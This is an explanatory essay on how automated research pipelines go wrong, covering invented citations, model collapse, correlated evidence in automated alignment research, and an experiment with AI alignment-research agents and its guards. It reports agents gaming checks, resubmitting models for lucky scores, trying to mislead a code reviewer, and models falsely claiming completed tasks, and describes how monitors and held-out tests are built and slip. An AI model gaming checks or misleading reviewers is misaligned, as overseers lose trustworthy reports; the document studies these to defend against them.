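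An automated pipeline can run this search in seconds for every sentence. Its citations would be informative only if it recorded every paper it looked at, including those that contradicted the draft. If the search finds nothing suitable, a model may invent a reference. *Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which William Walters and Esther Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics. They could not verify the existence of the works cited in 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's. Both models are long out of date, but similar references have since appeared in the published literature.

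### Counting invented references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review.

A program looked up each reference's title in two large catalogues. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to non-academic material and repaired badly extracted titles before a final search in Google Scholar. Any search like this misses some real references, so Zhao and colleagues measured the share without a match before language models came into wide use and counted only the later increase above that share. They did not label individual references as invented.

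By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to December, the estimated total for 2025 would be 146,932 invented references. The excess could include other new kinds of reference that catalogues miss, but it was larger in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, which supports the main explanation.

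Maxim Topaz and colleagues found a smaller number when they audited more than three years of PubMed Central papers for *The Lancet* in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives their total as 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

The methods probably explain most of the gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identifier, and an invented reference may well have none. As Practical Neurology notes, they also estimated how often the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed. Their total is therefore best read as a minimum.

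Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team flagged had not been corrected.

Conference papers show the same problem on a smaller scale:

- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers, and its staff checked each suspicious reference by hand. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.
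- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in computing-education papers. At the SIGCSE conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

One of the computing-education references combined a real title with authors who had not written the paper. Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so they would have missed it. It is even harder to catch a real paper that is cited correctly but doesn't support the claim. A pipeline that rejects every reference it can't find in a catalogue will remove invented references but not citations of this kind.

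### From the published paper back to the search

Existing checks let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check references. They also examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

Google Scholar now lists some invented papers only because other papers cite them, so someone who checks one of these references there may conclude that the paper is real. Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since it accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it consistently. It would accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied, which is one reason their estimate may be too low.

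When author names on the invented references matched real people, those people had published 68.8% more than those on comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors. A pipeline that surveys a field from references like these could report that a few famous researchers dominate it, when the pattern comes partly from the model.

Conferences have responded by rejecting papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, searched its 2026 submissions for references to documents that don't exist. The search program raised many false alarms, such as real foreign-language papers cited under translated titles, so at least three people checked each flagged submission (ICLR, 2026). The organisers rejected every confirmed case and allowed appeals, but gave no separate count.

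The ACL conference on language processing found invented references in more than 100 papers it had accepted for 2026. It rejected all of those papers, which must now go through the normal resubmission process.

ArXiv went further and threatened authors with a one-year suspension. Its scientific director, quoted in CERN Courier (2026), said the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", which includes invented references and leftover comments from the model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after the suspension, authors must get their papers accepted elsewhere before arXiv will take them. The experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) approved of the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

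These penalties give authors a reason to check their references, but they do little about the invented papers already in catalogues or real papers cited for claims they don't support. A system that finds passages before it writes can help with both. Meiklejohn describes one, OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers, answers from the passages it retrieves and then checks the answer against them. OpenScholar can still misread a paper, but a reader can compare each sentence with its source.

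### A bell curve that learns from itself

Published text also becomes training data. This route is slower because the text has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it. The danger is *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data.

A bell curve shows the mechanism without any language model. Suppose the lengths of human research notes follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_0^2$. A very simple "model" fits a curve to 100 notes and generates 100 new lengths from it. The next model fits a curve to those, and so on. The usual fit uses the sample average $\bar x$ and sets the new variance to

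$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2, \qquad E[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The expected variance shrinks because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. With $n = 100$, it falls by 1% per generation, so after 100 generations about 37% of the original variance remains ($0.99^{100}$).

A few runs with unusually wide curves raise that average, so the median variance after 100 generations is lower, at only about 13% of the original. Dividing by $n-1$ in the formula removes the expected loss, but the median still falls to about 36%. The centre of the curve also shifts, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Later models therefore produce notes of increasingly similar length, and that length may be wrong.

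Larger samples slow this down a great deal. With 10,000 notes per generation, the expected variance is still 99% of the original after 100 generations. But a fact that appears in one of every 10,000 notes has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. A model trained only on a sample without that fact can't learn it, and neither can its successors.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper that brought the problem to wide attention, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on generated text. The output became less diverse and eventually stopped resembling the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes their distinction between early collapse, when models lose rare cases, and late collapse, when little variety is left.

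### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, each generation discards all earlier data, but developers can keep human writing when they train new models. Several groups responded to Shumailov and colleagues by letting old and new data accumulate.

The arithmetic then changes completely. Suppose each model fits its curve to the original 100 notes and all the generated ones so far. The $k$th batch is only one part in $k$ of the data, so its sampling error moves the overall average much less. The expected variance after $T$ generations is

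$$\sigma_0^2\prod_{k=1}^{T}\Big(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\Big).$$

For $n = 100$, this never falls below 98% of the original, even though only 1% of the data are human-written by the hundredth generation. Part of the benefit comes from the growing data set, which contains 10,000 notes by then and takes more compute to train on.

Researchers still disagree about how widely this reassurance applies. *Position* (2025) argues that keeping a fixed share of real data prevents collapse but isn't necessary, because accumulating data keeps the error bounded even as the real share falls toward zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) supports this for well-behaved models but proves that others can collapse badly even when data accumulate. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

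The more pessimistic view draws on a result called *strong model collapse*, which *Context Collapse* summarises as a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with bounded error if the two sides mean different things by collapse. A model could stop benefiting from more data, which is a real problem for its developer, without getting worse in every generation. The bell curve has no such plateau, so we can't use it to determine whether large language models reach one.

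Accumulation also has a practical limit, because it protects the old data but adds nothing about events after models began to write much of the web. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists a second remedy, adding fresh real data in every generation. To do that, developers have to tell human writing from generated text, and they have to rely on the same unreliable detectors as the designers of search tools.

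### When someone selects the training data

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They can keep only the outputs that people prefer or that pass a test, which turns training into a slow selection loop. *When Models Don't Collapse* deliberately excludes this case by assuming that no corrective signal is available.

A simple model separates selection from the luck of sampling. Let $p_0(x)$ be the original spread of texts and $w(x)$ the probability of keeping text $x$. If samples are unlimited and each new model learns exactly what remains, the spread after $T$ generations is

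$$p_T(x) \propto p_0(x)\,w(x)^T.$$

Suppose people mildly prefer notes of average length. They keep all notes of that length, 95% of notes one standard deviation away and 80% of notes two away, with the share kept following a bell-shaped curve. The variance in length falls to 47% of the original after 10 generations and 8% after 100. Larger samples don't prevent this loss, because sampling error doesn't cause it.

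By contrast, a perfect verifier sets $w$ to 1 for correct texts and 0 for false ones. Since 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any power, all the narrowing happens in the first generation, which removes the false texts and preserves the variety of the correct ones. A verifier that keeps false texts more readily than correct ones has the same effect as Model D in the invented pipeline, and each new model will repeat the false claims more often.

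## Adding up findings that share the same flaws

People usually read several research notes on a question and become more confident when the notes agree. Most of the errors described so far are in individual texts, where a careful check might find them. But a body of research can mislead readers even when every item in it is sound and states its uncertainty correctly, because they may misjudge how much each item adds to the others.

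### Ten findings and one flaw

Suppose a pipeline produces ten findings in favour of a claim, and each is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this factor of three the *likelihood ratio*. If the findings are independent, their ratios multiply, so together they favour the claim by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ to 1. A reader who started at even odds would then put the chance that the claim is false below 0.002%.

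Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the ten studies share a flaw, such as a faulty data set, that would produce all ten findings even if the claim were false. The probability of seeing all ten is at most 1 if the claim is true and at least 0.1 if it is false, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all ten} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{all ten} \mid \text{false})} \le \frac{1}{0.1} = 10.$$

The undecided reader must still allow at least a 9% chance that the claim is false.

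Ten to one is only a ceiling, and the real figure can be much lower. Suppose the flaw produces a supporting finding every time, whether or not the claim is true. Without the flaw, a study supports a true claim with probability 8/9 and a false one with probability 2/9. Each finding on its own then has a ratio of exactly 3, with the risk of the flaw already included. For $n$ findings that all agree, the ratio is

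$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9\,(8/9)^n}{0.1 + 0.9\,(2/9)^n}.$$

| Findings, all in favour | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3.8 |

Ten findings are barely stronger evidence than one. The ratio falls after the third finding because sound studies sometimes miss a true claim, so a long unbroken run of successes suggests that the studies share the flaw. After 100 successes in a row, the ratio would be almost exactly 1, and the reader would have learned almost nothing about the claim.

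Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that a badly run line-up leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are badly run, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

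In the example with ten findings, an eleventh from a study that cannot share the flaw would triple the ratio, from 3.8 to 11.3, while another from the same method would lower it slightly. An occasional contrary result would also be reassuring, because the flaw would not have produced it. But a selection loop may discard such results, which is another reason to keep the trace log.

### An argument about automated alignment research

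Some researchers hope that AI agents will do a growing share of the work on alignment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Their argument is conceptual, with no new experiments. It doesn't depend on sabotage, since they assume that the first agents are not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

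Under the plan, each generation of agents works with people to study the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task does not. People may still judge the result of a fuzzy task well. Few could define what a bus looks like, but almost anyone can check whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks* in this research, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", which does not exist.

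The next premise is that alignment research can't avoid such tasks. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or signals inside the network, and judge what the results imply about the behaviour they care about. They must also combine many uncertain results into one estimate.

In an *output-level failure*, a study reaches a wrong conclusion and its reviewers miss the mistake. In an *aggregation-level failure*, every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the people or agents who combine them misjudge how the studies' uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rest on the same theory of how agents behave, an error in that theory undermines them all.

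Papers may share a weakness because the same model wrote them or because they use the same methods. Their human reviewers may also have the same biases. Some of these links are easy to spot, but others don't show up in pairwise comparisons, so low correlations between pairs of papers can't rule out a common failure. For example, three checks could depend on two fair coin tosses. Check A fails if the first coin lands heads, check B fails if the second does, and check C fails if the coins match. Any two checks fail together a quarter of the time, just as independent checks would. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, while independent checks would do so only an eighth of the time.

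The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Human research has undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research may be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people overlook.
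- Agents make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model that is taking it.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, which makes their errors more alike.
- Agents produce so much research that a safety assessment could rest on far more papers, with more hidden links between them.
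- Solutions for very advanced AI may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Researchers can already test the third reason, but the last concerns systems that don't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports as evidence that current models produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed a task. These figures support the claim that models produce such work, but not that reviewers miss it, since the developers could only count the cases they caught.

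The final premise is that alignment can't rely on later correction. Physicists abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory, and the long delay did little harm. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers could deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because undetected errors matter less when finding them late does little harm. The premise is weaker if early failures are small and visible. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that this will last as models become more capable.

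### Compared with human research

Human researchers also share data, methods and fashionable theories, so the argument depends on how much more often AI studies are wrong for the same reason. In the simple calculation, a 5% chance of a shared flaw in human research would cap the ratio at 20 to 1, and a 10% chance in AI research would cap it at 10 to 1. Nobody has measured these chances for whole bodies of research. The finding that correlated errors made nine model judges worth about two independent ones comes from tests on short questions, with no human comparison.

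The closest evidence comes from studies in which many analysts receive the same data and question. In one, 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, 20 times each. Codex tried about 18 statistical models per run, close to the human average of 16, and its methods were about as varied as the human ones. Claude Code tried about 53 models per run. The agents' estimates mostly resembled the human ones, which is evidence against the idea that AI analysts all do the same thing.

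In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude agents answered six questions about ten years of stock-market trading. Their disagreements came from the same defensible choices that human analysts make, but spanned a narrower range. On trading volume, whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in estimates. Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. Much of it disappeared when the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. A selection loop that uses winning drafts as seeds can reduce variety in the same way.

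Agents also seem to propose somewhat less varied research ideas than humans do. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas in a given area covered 7.5% less ground than human papers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared asking one model ten times for materials science hypotheses with asking ten different models. Using different models raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6.

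But varied methods don't guarantee independent errors. Every analyst in these studies used the same data, so a fault in the data would have affected them all. Shared instructions can also cause shared errors. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, though the estimates hardly changed. If an organisation gives ten agents the same slanted prompt, their verdicts could all match because of the prompt alone.

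Reviewers may not notice shared flaws. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas, and they often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Even so, an independent AI reviewer passed 86% of their reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%.

Published human research is not always transparent either. Gao and Xiao had agents rerun ten published studies under many defensible choices, and five of the studies had made a robustness claim that their own data did not support.

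### Whether models notice that evidence overlaps

To write safety assessments, agents must recognise overlapping evidence and give it less weight. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* that a model can recognise the overlap and still not give it less weight. They gave GPT-5.5 a medical claim, a report of a clinical trial that supported it, and two further papers, one from the same trial and one from a different trial. On three medical topics, the model identified the different trial in all ten attempts. But when asked separately to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts on each topic.

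On each of two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. Five topics are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but they show that asking a model whether two papers are related is a poor way to predict how it will use them.

Leading models can combine overlapping evidence accurately when the prompt describes the overlap. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models puzzles with three reports from each of two sources and stated exactly how the reports depended on one another. In one version, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth 2.64. Telling the two stronger models to count each source once made their answers worse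 when the reports were independent, because they then ignored useful evidence.

Research papers don't come with a note on how their errors are related, and a shared assumption is harder to spot than copied text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one news report and 90% when it saw three identical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none when it was told in a note that the three reports were reprints of one story. When the reports were worded differently, it accepted 36%, even though it was told they were rewrites of one story. Ten papers built on the same assumption would look more like the reworded reports than the reprints.

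Models that weigh evidence have the same weakness as the model judges described earlier. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested twelve models and found that they more readily adopt a wrong answer if they were already likely to give it.

People make this kind of mistake too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls it *correlation neglect* and cites several experiments in which people treated overlapping sources as independent. Having a person make the final assessment is therefore not enough unless they know what the studies share.

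### Objections

In a forum discussion about the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader replied that people already know AI research contains mistakes and will discount it. Millions of AI papers might then influence opinion only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity rather than false confidence.

This is a reasonable prediction about cautious readers, but they have to apply the discount to the body of research as a whole. If a reader halves each finding's ratio from 3 to 1.5, ten findings still multiply to about 58 to 1, nearly six times the ceiling in the first example, and 100 findings give a ratio with 18 digits. A reader who limits the combined ratio avoids the false confidence but, as predicted, gains little from the extra papers.

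Another reader thought the paper understated the problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how often mortgages would default together. Each model looked correct, and better arithmetic with the same data would not have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the framing. A group of agents that all accept one way of posing the alignment problem could be in the same position.

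A third objection was that the paper describes safety tests on the next model, while many people hope that agents will develop a new theory of alignment. The argument applies less directly to mathematics, where others can check a proof. But someone must still judge whether the theory's assumptions fit a real AI system, which is a fuzzy task.

Some researchers expect measurable tasks to avoid the problem. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, for example, work toward a numerical score. An engineer in the forum discussion pointed out that testers of physical machines can measure how many relevant situations they have covered, which replaces one large judgement with many smaller checks. The engineer also accepted that measuring coverage does not help with combining correlated evidence.

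Measurement removes some errors, because an agent can't easily use persuasion to get a better score on a well-guarded test. But the score may not reflect alignment. Bowkis and colleagues add that work that seems clear-cut involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to interpret a result. They expect agents to propose their own measures eventually. A flaw in one of these measures would then affect every study that tried to improve scores on it. The ten findings are limited by this kind of shared flaw.

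### Two possible remedies

Since human approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents to do them well. One is *generalisation*, training agents on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

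Only someone who can judge the new experiment can confirm that the skill has carried over. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still design a bad experiment. A detailed theory of how models generalise would help, but researchers don't have one. The alternative is to get better at judging the hard task directly.

That is the aim of the other approach, *scalable oversight*, which uses AI assistance or a structured procedure to help people supervise work they could not judge alone. In a debate, for instance, two agents argue over an answer until a person has to decide only one key point. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems. The first is that some of the smaller questions into which the original is divided will still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. This is tolerable if each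 question is easier than the original. The second, more serious problem is combining the answers, because existing methods work best when the parts form a logical argument, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in unknown ways.

One partial solution is to map which results depend on which assumptions, as some safety engineers do with *Bayesian belief networks*. Such a map makes known links explicit but can't include an assumption nobody has noticed.

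Another approach is to use fewer papers. Picking the most important ones would simplify the map, but people would then have to trust whoever picked them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has learned. They would score these by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original research's conclusions. People would have much less to read, but the new studies would score well for reproducing the old conclusions, including any that came from a shared flaw.

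## Testing a pipeline with evidence it cannot shape

One finding from a method that cannot share a flaw with earlier findings can add more evidence than ten findings that might share it. To get such evidence about a pipeline, its designers need a test that the models can't see, influence or choose. This is hard to arrange because a selection loop will favor outputs that exploit any weakness in a test it can access.

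In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study that combined several safeguards against this. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in text the model is processing). The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

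### Five agents and a leaderboard

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose an idea, wrote a program that trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and submitted the trained model for scoring. The scores and code went to a forum that all five could read, and a leaderboard ranked the methods. Agents could build on the highest-ranked methods, which made this a selection loop.

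The score combined three to five public benchmarks. If a model scored $s_0$ on a benchmark before training and $s_1$ afterwards, the method had closed this share of the gap to a perfect score:

$$c = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

The leaderboard used the geometric mean of the shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_m)^{1/m}$. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 60%, but one that closes 90% on two and none on the third scores zero, even though its ordinary average is also 60%.

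Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which the agents worked on only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks they had not worked on, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

### The guards

Each fault had a held-out benchmark that did not count toward the leaderboard and had to test the same kind of failure with different material. For jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise), it used types of disguise that the other benchmarks didn't contain. For power seeking and privacy, it was a separate part of a benchmark the agents were already working on, so it was a weaker test of whether a method carries over to new situations.

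A separate program did all the scoring. Agents gave it trained models and got back only total scores. The held-out questions belonged to a user account whose files the agents had no permission to read, so keeping the questions secret did not depend on the agents following instructions.

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and explaining why it should work. The system froze this text before any result existed and later posted it with the result, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit. A frozen explanation can still be wrong even if the score is good, because among 150 explanations written in advance, some will precede a good score by luck.

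Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code before it ran and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a larger model. A further check compared the code with the paper, and any later edit needed new approval. Since the reviewer was the same model as the researchers, it may have overlooked the same things they did.

Finally, every attempt began in a fresh session, where the agent had a file of its earlier attempts and scores instead of the old conversation. A mistaken idea could still pass from one attempt to the next through this file or the forum, as it could between the chained calls of Mitra and Ulukus.

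### Gains outside the loop

In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported that the agents' best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap on the benchmarks the agents worked on. The methods closed more than 50% of the gap for six of the ten faults.

The held-out benchmarks give better evidence. The leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on all ten. If training had made no difference, this would happen only about once in a thousand tries. At least some of the improvement was therefore real, although the number of wins does not show how large it was.

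Chen and colleagues then took the leading methods for each fault, picked the one with the best held-out score, and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains persisted, but they scored the larger model on the same held-out benchmark they had used to pick the method, so the test didn't show whether the gains would hold on new questions.

The final test used Petri, an audit that had played no part in any of the earlier choices. In Petri, one model invents situations and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length.

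For two faults, they also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower ratings are safer:

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. The winner on deception was no better than a method near the median. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be no more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models may have reached their limit, or that further gains were too slow for the experiment to detect. Luck may also have inflated the highest scores. Whatever the reason, a designer who had looked only at the leaderboard would have overestimated the value of the last hundred or so attempts.

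### What the guards let through

Each top score on the leaderboards is the best of roughly 150, so the winner's curse inflates it. This also complicates the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers chose, but people contributed only one to seven ideas per fault and could not revise them after seeing a result.

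In a fairer comparison, 30 agent runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so starting from a human idea gave the agents no measurable advantage.

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' work for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In the rest, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the code reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cases. Agents can resubmit a model without access to hidden data, so keeping the data secret can't prevent this. Averaging all the scores of an unchanged model would remove the incentive to resubmit it.

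The agents also converged on one kind of method for each fault. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers. Starting from varied ideas made little difference. In seven runs on jailbreaks, each of the five agents began with a different human idea. The methods were at first as varied as an even split among about 3.7 types, but by the second half of the runs this number had fallen to about 1.3. If the favoured approach has a weakness that the benchmarks don't cover, nearly every method on the leaderboard will share it.

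Another guard was meant to ensure that safer models had not become less capable. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a capability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, each interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 6.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

to either side, so two such intervals overlap unless accuracy falls by about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the smallest drop that the check would catch at roughly 11 to 13 points. In fact, scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed.

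Comparing the models question by question would be more sensitive, since both answered the same questions. Suppose training changes 30 of 200 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, for a net loss of 10 percentage points. The two models' intervals would overlap, but chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 only about once in 450 tries.

Selection can also produce a method that barely passes a check. In a separate week-long experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten faults at once, and a check rejected models that refused more harmless requests than before. The highest-scoring submission, at 48.0, failed this check. The best one that passed scored 21.6, and the lower end of its confidence interval for refusals was exactly at the limit. The check prevented a large loss of helpfulness, but the selected method probably still made the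 model somewhat less helpful.

The week-long experiment used Petri as the score to improve, so Petri could not serve as an independent test there. It could in the main study, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. A judge from the same company as the research agents may rely on the same assumptions about safe behaviour. People or another company's model could rate a sample of the conversations to check this.

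The held-out benchmarks were also public, so Claude may have read about them during training. The guards kept the questions out of the loop but could not remove what the agents already knew.

### Why a held-out test wears out

If a designer tries ten versions of a pipeline on the same held-out test and keeps the best, the test becomes part of another selection loop, which is slower and includes a person.

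In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) gives the example of testing many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne until one shows a link by chance. Statisticians can correct for this if the analyst fixes the list of colours in advance. The correction is much harder when each test depends on earlier results, because each choice multiplies the number of possible analyses, as Google noted when it announced the work.

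An invented example shows how much a program can learn from total scores alone. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and a program submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 55%. But the program can also reverse every set that scored below half and then take the majority answer to each question. After $k$ submissions on $n$ questions, it will score about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

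where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. That is 60% after 100 submissions and 79% after 1,000. The program still knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions.

According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries a data set can support may grow exponentially with its size if the analyst chooses them all in advance, but grows only in proportion to its size if each query depends on earlier answers.

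### Making a held-out set last longer

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Reusable Holdout*, published a partial remedy in 2015. The analyst can use the training data freely, but only a program called Thresholdout has access to the held-out data. Let $\phi$ be a quantity the analyst wants to check, such as a model's accuracy, with an average of $E_t[\phi]$ on the training data and $E_h[\phi]$ on the held-out data. The program answers

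$$
\begin{cases}
E_t[\phi] & \text{if } \lvert E_h[\phi]-E_t[\phi]\rvert \le T + \eta,\\
E_h[\phi] + \xi & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $T$ is a threshold and $\eta$ and $\xi$ are small random amounts.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 70% on the training data and 69% on the held-out data, the program returns 70%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If another model scores 82% and 71%, the program returns the held-out score plus a random amount, for example 72%. The analyst learns that the 82% was misleading but doesn't learn the exact held-out score.

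IBM Research (2015) explained the two ideas behind a program that lets analysts reuse held-out data. An analyst who has not overfitted the training data should learn nothing about the held-out data, and a little noise can stop other analysts from overfitting to the held-out data. The program also has a budget, which shrinks each time the averages on the training and held-out data differ too much. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) specifies that the program stops answering when the budget runs out.

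According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries this method allows can grow with the square of the data set's size, so doubling the data allows about four times as many queries instead of twice as many. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related method by Blum and Hardt for competition leaderboards. Their method raises a competitor's score only after a clear improvement, which would have made the agents' lucky resubmissions less rewarding.

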